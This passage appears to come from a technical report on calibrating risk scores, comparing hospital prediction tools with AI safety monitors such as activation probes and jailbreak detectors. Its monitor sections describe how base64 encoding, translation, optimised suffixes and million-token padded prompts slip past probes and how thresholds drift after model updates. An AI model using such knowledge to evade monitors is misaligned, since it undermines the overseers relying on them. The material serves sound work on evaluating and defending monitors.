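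van Klaveren and colleagues moved two models for death within 28 days between countries. They had developed one on Dutch patients from the first wave and the other on New York patients, and they tested both on second-wave patients in each place.

| Model | Tested in | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| Dutch | New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
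| New York | New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 |
| New York | Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 |

The New York model ranked patients by risk more accurately in the Netherlands than in New York, but its probabilities were too high in both places. Mortality among New York patients had fallen from 21.0% in the first wave to 10.1% in the second. The Dutch model stayed well calibrated for Dutch patients partly because its developers had adjusted it to death rates at the end of the first wave.

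Changing the intercept and slope made both models considerably more useful for predicting deaths in New York. For predicting intensive care admission in the Netherlands, the same change led to worse decisions at the thresholds where the models had been useful. van Klaveren and colleagues think a straight-line correction was too simple there. A hospital should therefore test the score again after recalibrating it.

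### Epic's tools at other hospitals

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction tools on more than 2.3 million patients in total. They compared the average AUROC for each tool with the figures Epic had reported:

| Tool | Average in outside tests | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
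| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index did about as well as Epic had reported, and the others did worse. For every tool, Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences instead of chance. That percentage is high partly because chance variation is tiny in studies with tens of thousands of patients. The range of results is easier to interpret. In one network of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model's AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore can't reliably predict where in that range it will fall from an average of 0.65.

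Most of the studies did not report calibration, so Patel and colleagues could not assess whether the tools' probabilities were any good.

Hospitals can train the second version of the sepsis model on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had already done this training. The results still differed a great deal across the four systems.

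| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per correct alert, 12-hour window | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Michigan would have to alert staff at a score of 14 and Emory at 37 to catch the same share of cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its flags were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The model also did better at hospitals where more sepsis began before or soon after arrival, since those cases are easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay.

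Laboratory routines affected the results too. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan, so the AUROCs leave out many patients for whom the model could give no usable warning.

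### Local validation in small hospitals

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a tool silently before showing its scores to staff, to pay for a full local validation, and to keep monitoring afterwards. This is sound advice because sites differ, but many hospitals don't follow it. Of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check the models' accuracy on their own patients, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, and rural hospitals do so less often than well-resourced ones.

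Small hospitals may also have too few patients to recalibrate a score properly. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission score at one urban hospital and two smaller ones in the same Tennessee network. The urban hospital needed 14,244 patients to recalibrate the score under published sample-size guidelines, and it had about 42,000 a year. The smallest hospital needed 15,299 and had 1,584 in 2024. It would need almost ten years to reach the target at that rate, and by then its early records would be out of date.

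Pooling the network's records did not solve the problem. The urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them, so the pooled map was almost the same as the urban one. Brown and colleagues also tried copying local records until there were enough, which seemed to help the medium-sized hospital but not the smallest. Copies add no information about new patients, and in a simulation with intensive care records from many US hospitals, the copied records gave slightly worse calibration than the originals.

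In the same simulation, Brown and colleagues tested several ways of generating artificial patients with neural networks. At the smallest group of southern hospitals, the best of these methods beat a map fitted on local records alone, but the pooled map beat both. At two of the three smaller groups in the north-east, local records worked best, even though these groups had fewer records than the guidelines require.

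A small hospital can still set its own intercept and borrow the slope from the rest of the network. If a tenth of the smallest Tennessee hospital's patients in 2024 were readmitted, it had about 158 readmissions, enough to estimate the overall level of risk to within about 16% either way. Bayesian methods, which Binuya and colleagues consider usable at any sample size, adjust more gradually, starting from the network's values and moving towards the local ones as evidence accumulates. With so few outcomes, the hospital would still have to rely on the network's data to estimate the risk for its highest-scoring patients.

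## Recalibrating after the AI model or its users change

A hospital score can lose its calibration when patients or routines change. The same can happen to an AI monitor even if only the company that built it runs it. When the company replaces its model with a newer version, the same prompt produces different activations, as if a hospital had replaced all its thermometers. When new people start using the product, the prompts change.

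### A frozen probe on an updated model

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated models without changing the probes that monitored them. Storing a model's weights at lower precision usually didn't damage the probes' performance, but fine-tuning (further training on extra data) often did. Duan judged the damage mainly by how well the probes ranked cases, counting a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

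In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) asked instead whether a threshold still flags its intended share of harmless prompts after the model changes. They trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then swapped in the updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests across 16 public updates, using two datasets for two of the updates. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them, so they redrew the sample 1,000 times and averaged the results.

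The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. These six show the range ("Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions):

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to its Instruct version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
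| Gemma 2 9B to its Instruct version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to its Instruct version | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from all the redrawn samples, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and none of the 18 tests showed a larger change. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

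Any probability attached to a flag would have become badly wrong. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a flag is correct fell from 3.8% to 0.5% in the first row. In the last row it rose from about 7% to about 40%, because the probe had almost stopped flagging harmless prompts, but the probe also missed 63% of the harmful ones, up from 26%.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first half of the study, which mostly compared models before and after instruction training. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in that half, so they can't say which difference mattered. Only one test showed a large fall, which is too few to tell how common such falls are. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. The study also assumes, without evidence from any company, that someone would replace a model and keep the old threshold.

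### How the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

In this example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same distribution with a mean of 2. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The next table shows how several kinds of change affect this example.

| Change | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
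|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Every score grows by half | 0 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 0.92 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |

In the second row, both curves shift to the right while the threshold stays at 2.33. Each harmful prompt still outranks the same harmless prompts as before, so AUROC doesn't change, but many more harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. The figures are close to those for the Mistral update. In the third row, the curves stretch instead of shifting, with a similar effect. In the fourth, the probe loses three-quarters of its detections, but the false-positive rate shows no sign of a problem.

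*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) made the same comparison with constructed scores. Shifting every score left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, close to chance. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened.

Shire and Kim tested whether real updates mostly shift and stretch the scores. They took the harmless prompts' old scores, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many now exceeded the threshold. In the second half of the study, for which they had written down their predictions in advance, they did this for 63 combinations of an update and a layer (a stage of the model's computation). The reconstructed change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57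 of them. This slightly overstates how well the method works, because in most of the 63 the rate had barely moved. In the other 22, the reconstruction was within a factor of 1.5 in 17 cases, but in only 9 when it used the change in the mean alone.

### Finding the failure and re-setting the threshold

A developer can turn this into a check that needs no new labels. Score the stored harmless prompts on the old and new models, and calculate the mean and standard deviation each time. Treating both sets of scores as bell curves, work out what share of each lies above the threshold. If the share has at least doubled or halved, the threshold needs attention. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of an update and a layer from the first half of the study, and scored it on harmless prompts that the check had not used:

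| Check | Failures it flagged | Sound thresholds it passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by Duan's limits | 1.9% | 100% |
| Mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference in the harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Simple counting works about as well as the bell curves, so developers have little reason to avoid the check. A general measure of similarity between two models' activations was less helpful. It stayed at or above 0.993 (1 means identical) between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, even though the false-positive rate tripled.

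To recalibrate, the developer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In all nine tests in the first half of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It didn't always restore the true-positive rate, which fell from 40% of harmful prompts before the Mistral update to 35% after the update and reset. In most of the other tests, the true-positive rate stayed close to its old value or rose.

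More elaborate repairs did worse on this measure. Duan had proposed mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones. When Shire and Kim tried that, AUROC held up, but the false-positive rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in six or all nine of the first-half tests, depending on the type of map.

The stored prompts have to resemble what harmless users send. Shire and Kim drew theirs from the same collection as their test prompts. They cite an anonymous 2026 paper, *The Base Case*, in which re-setting on prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

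### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) kept the models fixed and changed the users. The study tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. Four detectors use a model's internal signals, and a fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the text is. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, taken from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

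The ranges below cover four language models. The last column gives the average detection rate across twelve types of jailbreak after the researchers re-set the thresholds using real users' prompts.

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Jailbreaks caught after re-setting |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% |
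| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12–25% |

On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so a rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most of the rates were higher. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat did better for MTK, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number. Dolly prompts get lower scores than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because other Dolly prompts were among the examples of normal use that define the score.

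An automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless, so some of the prompts counted here as false positives may be harmful. But removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

Gao found a similar gap within a single benchmark for agents. Thresholds meant to limit the false alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Re-setting the thresholds on real users' prompts fixed most of the false-positive problem and exposed another one. These are results for MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts:

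| Jailbreak type | Model | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJP (prompts found in circulation) | Llama 2 | 0.981 | 96% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | Llama 2 | 0.969 | 94% |
| SAA (request plus an optimised suffix) | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11% |
| SAA | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 11% |
| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.918 and still catch almost no jailbreaks at a low false-positive rate if the jailbreaks all get similar scores. Suppose every jailbreak scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the rest. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed catches no jailbreaks. The results for SAA on Llama 2 look much like this. Raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increases detection from 11% to 100%.

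At a 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average across the twelve types, though average AUROCs reached 0.962.

A developer who has examples of a new attack can rebuild the score using them, but it may then detect other attacks less well. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement did not improve detection of SAA and cut detection of the other types from 47% to about 10%.

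### A map from score to probability on new inputs

Mapping every score to a probability can go wrong in more ways than setting a threshold, which needs to be right at only one point. Luo and colleagues, whose score for harmful intent sometimes ranked harmful outputs below harmless ones, also tested whether its probabilities of harmful intent carry over to new inputs. On held-out requests from the original collection, the score ranked requests very well, but its calibration slope was 0.545, so its predictions were too extreme. Platt scaling on part of the original data brought the slope to 1.019 and cut the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009.

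They then froze the map and applied it to requests from other sources. This is how the raw scores did on those requests before the map:

| Requests | AUROC | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| English, after round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak (a jailbreak collection) | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
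| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.43 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.42 |

The frozen map improved calibration in five of the shifted sets but did not make the scores reliable probabilities in all of them. On the round-trip English requests, it raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171. The map shrank log-odds to a little over half their size, which was right for the original requests but too much for the round-trip ones. This left the round-trip requests with a slope of 1.49, meaning their predicted probabilities were not extreme enough. The problem did not show up in AUROC, because the score ranked these requests slightly better than the original ones.

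Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot help if harmful requests no longer tend to score higher than harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues encoded both kinds of request in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, AUROC fell to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For requests translated into Japanese it was 0.228, so harmless requests tended to score higher than harmful ones. The researchers suspect that their translation made the Japanese requests too much alike.

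The probabilities would need the base-rate correction before anyone used them on ordinary traffic, even for requests like the original ones, because 78% of the held-out requests were harmful.

### Short prompts and long ones

Users can also change a monitor's inputs by pasting in more text. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose every threshold using short prompts. They then hid harmful requests in code-padded prompts close to a million tokens long. The harmless test prompts were ordinary user traffic, and the long ones were padded similarly.

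| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
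| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores across a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.0006. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long prompt has many more harmless tokens that could score high by chance. DeepMind's researchers preferred the ten-token window, a compromise between the two. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

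Checking a monitor only on harmless traffic can make a failing monitor look improved. On long prompts, the averaging probe's false-positive rate halved, but it missed almost all attacks. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a flag on a short prompt has about an 8% chance of being correct, and a flag on a long one about 0.2%.

### What harmless prompts cannot restore

Harmless prompts are enough to reset a false-positive rate. But like the reference set behind an anomaly score, they don't provide the base rate or the true-positive rate, so they aren't enough to re-estimate the chance that a flag is correct. Suppose attackers on Llama 2 switch from AutoDAN to SAA and other users don't change their behavior. At MTK's 5% setting, the threshold needs no adjustment because the harmless scores stay the same. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak both before and after the switch, the chance that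 a flag is correct drops from 1.7% to 0.2%, because MTK catches fewer SAA prompts.

Unlabelled live traffic can fill part of this gap. If *m* is the share of live traffic that the monitor flags, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

chance that a flag is correct = 1 − (1 − *b*)*f* / *m*

When harm is rare, 1 − *b* is nearly 1, so the developer seems to need only *f* and *m*. This gets around the problem when harm is fairly common and the stored harmless prompts match the live ones.

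The method requires too precise a false-positive rate to work for rare harm. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those, it flags 1.008% of live traffic, compared with 1% if no cases were harmful. Measuring the false-positive rate to within that 0.008 percentage points takes more than six million harmless cases, according to the sample-size rule in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026). The false-positive rate on the stored prompts would also have to match the rate on live harmless traffic just as closely, but Tehabsim and colleagues found false-positive rates several times too high after a change of prompts.

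Unlabelled traffic can also mislead when the share of harmful prompts changes. Shire and Kim tried moving the threshold so that the monitor flagged the same share of live traffic before and after an update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both times. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the places above the threshold, so keeping the flagged share constant pushed the threshold up. The monitor then caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

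Statisticians can do more without new labels if they assume something about what has changed:

| Assumption | What it allows | Where it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate has changed | Correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule | Model updates move the scores of both classes |
| The mix of inputs has changed, but each input is as likely to be harmful as before | Give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones | Million-token prompts have no counterpart among short ones |
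| Another model is already roughly calibrated for the new setting | Adjust the monitor to agree with it | Someone has to know that the other model is calibrated |

AUROC offers a partial test of the first assumption. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that AUROC stays the same if only the base rate changes, so a change in AUROC rules the assumption out, although the Mistral update shows that an unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm it. Where the assumption holds, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which estimated base rates worked almost as well as the true ones. For the second assumption, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also requires the old data to cover the kinds of input found in the new data. The third assumption comes from *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which recommends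 the method only when prior knowledge or a small labelled set supports the choice of reference model.

No general method avoids such assumptions. Shire and Kim cite a proof in another anonymous paper, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

A change of model is easier to handle than a change of users, at least when the outcome is harmful intent. A request for malware keeps its label after the update, so the developer can run old labelled prompts, both harmful and harmless, through the new model, fit a new map from anomaly signal to probability, and keep the old estimate of the base rate. For harmful output, the old labels no longer apply, because the new model may refuse what the old one answered, or the reverse. When the users change, the developer needs labelled cases from the new users. Among the hospital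 recalibration methods, even the smallest adjustment, changing the intercept, required outcomes from the new hospital.

### Is a stable false-positive rate enough?

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, makes a good case for not estimating probabilities. Attackers change their methods quickly and harmless traffic changes slowly, so security teams retrain their detectors often. Each retraining changes what a raw score means, which breaks the rules customers have built on it. Berlin therefore refits every release on harmless cases so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. A score of 0.3 means that 1% of harmless cases score at least as high, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. Customers can block at one score and send an alert at another without changing either threshold after an update.

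Berlin tested the method on card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. On payments not used for fitting, the 1% level flagged 1.02% of legitimate payments and the 0.01% level flagged 0.0093%. The test used a single detector on a single dataset, so it did not include an actual update.

This is nearly all an operator needs to plan the workload, because almost every flag is false when harm is rare. The method also needs only harmless cases, which every company has in quantity, though measuring low rates takes a lot of them. By Berlin's rule, measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless cases, and a rate of 0.001% takes 6.4 million. Gao calculates that certifying even a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and one benchmark in that study had only 23.

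Berlin's premise that harmless traffic is stable is reasonable for a product with settled customers, but much less so for one that has just opened to the public or started accepting long documents. For this reason, *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) recommends continually updating the baseline for its own anomaly score. With continual updating, however, a slow rise in harmful use could become part of the baseline.

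A stable false-positive rate also does not show whether the flags are worth acting on, and Berlin is clear that it is not a probability. At the 0.1% level, the card detector caught 83% of the fraud, and about 59% of its flags were correct. If fraud became ten times rarer, the same level would still flag 0.1% of legitimate payments, but only about 12% of its flags would be correct. A bank that froze cards at that level would then be freezing mostly innocent customers' cards, and could not detect this from the false-positive rate. Berlin judges detection separately, by comparing how much fraud each release catches at the same false-positive rate, which requires recent labeled fraud cases.

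## Acting on alarms and the outcomes this hides

Someone must still decide whether to act on a calibrated probability of harm. The right threshold for acting depends on how burdensome a response is and how much harm it prevents. Responses also change the outcomes that researchers later use to check the probabilities.

### The threshold for acting

Write *p* for the probability of harm, *C* for the cost of a needless response, and *B* for the net benefit of a warranted one, which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of responding. If staff respond to many cases with probability *p*, they gain *B* in a share *p* of them and lose *C* in the rest. The average gain per case is

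*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a needless pause wastes 5 minutes of a customer's time and a warranted one saves 495 minutes, a monitor should pause an agent whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%.

We can also work backwards from an alert threshold to the trade-off that would justify it. Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California, sends an alert when a patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours reaches 8% (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). That threshold is right if the benefit of a warranted response is 11.5 times the burden of a needless one. A handout from Stanford gives its hospital's threshold as a 20% chance of deterioration in 6 to 18 hours, which implies a ratio of four.

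Stanford didn't derive its threshold from costs, though. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues explain in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) that the hospital chose a score of 65 on the Epic Deterioration Index because, at that threshold, about 20% of flagged patients deteriorated and the index flagged about 20% of the patients who deteriorated. The first 20% therefore seems to be an average over everyone at or above the threshold. A patient who has just reached 65 probably has a lower risk, and that lower risk is the one the formula compares with the costs.

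*B* also depends on how often the response works. If the harm causes a loss of *H* and a response prevents it in a share *e* of cases, then *B* is *eH* − *C*, and the threshold becomes *C*/(*eH*). Halving the effectiveness of the response therefore doubles the threshold, and a response that never works isn't justified at any probability of harm.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a monitor does at a chosen threshold probability *p*ₜ:

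net benefit = (correct flags / *N*) − (false flags / *N*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *N* is the number of cases. The last factor equals *C*/*B*, so the formula converts false flags into the same units as correct ones.

The monitor described at the beginning watched 1,000 sessions and raised 16 correct flags and 49 false ones. If the benefit of a warranted response is nine times the harm of a needless one, *p*ₜ is 10%, and the net benefit per 1,000 sessions is 16 − 49/9, or about 10.6. This makes the monitor as useful as one that catches 10.6 harmful sessions with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0 for never responding and about −89 for responding to every session.

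At a *p*ₜ of 30%, the same monitor has a net benefit of −5, so the developer would do better to switch it off. Net benefit changes sign at a *p*ₜ of about 25%, the monitor's positive predictive value. AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't account for how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case.

### Graded responses

NEWS calls for stronger responses at higher totals, and an AI developer can grade responses in the same way. Suppose the harm is that an agent deletes a customer's files, and we measure everything in minutes of the customer's time:

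| Response | Cost if needless | Net benefit if warranted | Threshold if the alternative is doing nothing | Threshold if the alternative is the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files first | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | – |
| Pause and ask the customer | 5 | 800 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| End the session | 120 | 950 | 11% | 43% |

The last column applies the same formula to the extra downside and extra benefit of ending the session instead of asking the customer. The monitor should end sessions only when the risk is above 43%, because asking the customer provides most of the benefit with a small fraction of the downside. Ending the session at an 11% risk would still be better than doing nothing.

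### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

An alarm from a monitor that uses little computing power can also trigger a check by one that uses more. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as when it gives medical advice. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor. But the probes needed roughly a millionth of the computing power of the language models that performed about as well.

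McKenzie and colleagues then ran the probe on every conversation, sent only some of them to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those. This typically matched the performance of the language model alone with a half to a third of the compute. One fine-tuned model, for example, ranked conversations at least as well when it read only the 40% the probe was least certain about as when it read all of them.

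They defined "least certain" as closest to the median probe score, because the probe's outputs were not well calibrated. This rule suits their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. But in live traffic with 1 harmful conversation in 1,000, the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless conversation, so the rule would send the language model many harmless conversations and leave the highest-scoring ones unread. A developer with calibrated probabilities can instead send it the conversations whose probability of harm is near *C*/(*C* + *B*), where a second opinion could change the decision.

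False positives matter less at the first stage, because each one only triggers a second check. The probes caught a much larger share of high-stakes conversations at false-positive rates of 20–40%. But at 40%, the second monitor must process 40% of harmless traffic, so using two stages can't save much more than half of the computation. The second monitor also can't catch harmful conversations that the probe fails to pass on.

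### Alarm fatigue

For the second stage, Kaiser Permanente has specially trained nurses in another location read the records of patients who reach the threshold and contact the rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Hospital staff don't see the scores. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

The aim is to avoid alarm fatigue, in which staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to any. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study of automated NEWS alerts, in which clinicians complained of excessive alerts and nurses largely ignored the score. Neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. So a false alarm wastes the time it takes to check and also makes staff less likely to respond to the next alarm. If staff ignore half of the correct alarms at random, the system loses half of its benefit, however well it ranks risk.

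Some hospitals mute repeated alarms. After each alert, the system that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes stays silent about that patient for six hours. But muting can also silence useful alarms. Tuttle and colleagues suspect this happened in their simulation with a sepsis model.

### Whether alerts help patients

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know how much harm its response prevents. A study of the score's accuracy can't show this, so the hospital has to compare patients whose alerts reached staff with similar patients whose alerts did not.

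Gallo and colleagues made this comparison with a regression discontinuity design. At Stanford, when a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert to discuss the case using a checklist. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is much like one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second triggers the alert. The researchers fitted one line to outcomes just below 65 and another to outcomes just above it, and measured the gap between the lines at 65.

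Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). It had no clear effect on deaths, which were 0.4 points lower (confidence interval 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher). When the researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff had never seen, they found no significant gap at the threshold, which supports attributing the reduction to the alert.

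The result is somewhat fragile, because the interval includes zero when the analysis includes patients more than 9 points from the threshold. It also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Gallo and colleagues point out that doctors may already have noticed that a patient with a much higher score is in trouble. Staff also decide when to call a rapid-response team, and a nurse and doctor who are already discussing a patient have less reason to call one. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect a different way of getting help rather than less deterioration.

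Kaiser Permanente's study was much larger and measured deaths. The company introduced its alerts at 19 hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues calculated scores from records at hospitals that didn't yet have the system, to find the patients who would have set off an alert. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients whose alerts reached staff had died, compared with 20.4% of patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals without the system. After adjusting for severity of illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the researchers estimated that the system reduced the risk of death by 16% (interval 10% to 22%).

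The order of the hospitals was random only for the first three. The researchers also found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality, so they can't rule out a general improvement in hospital culture. But a general improvement should also have helped patients who never reached the threshold, although they had less risk to reduce. Their adjusted risk of death was only 3% lower, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

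### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Random assignment deals with this problem better. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose half of 74 hospital units to have staff see a green, yellow or red icon next to each patient's name. The icon showed the risk that CONCERN estimated from the pattern of nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks on a patient who worries them. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced the trial's publication in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

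The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in units with the icon, and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

The extra transfers may be part of how the system saved lives, but they also complicate the count of deaths. In the 2024 preprint, Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first bad event, and an unplanned transfer was one of those events. A patient who went to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer rather than a death. If the icon led staff to move more dying patients to intensive care, recorded deaths would have fallen even if no one was saved. Patients in the two groups were similarly ill, and the counting rule probably doesn't explain all of an effect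 this large, but the 35.6% could overstate the reduction in deaths.

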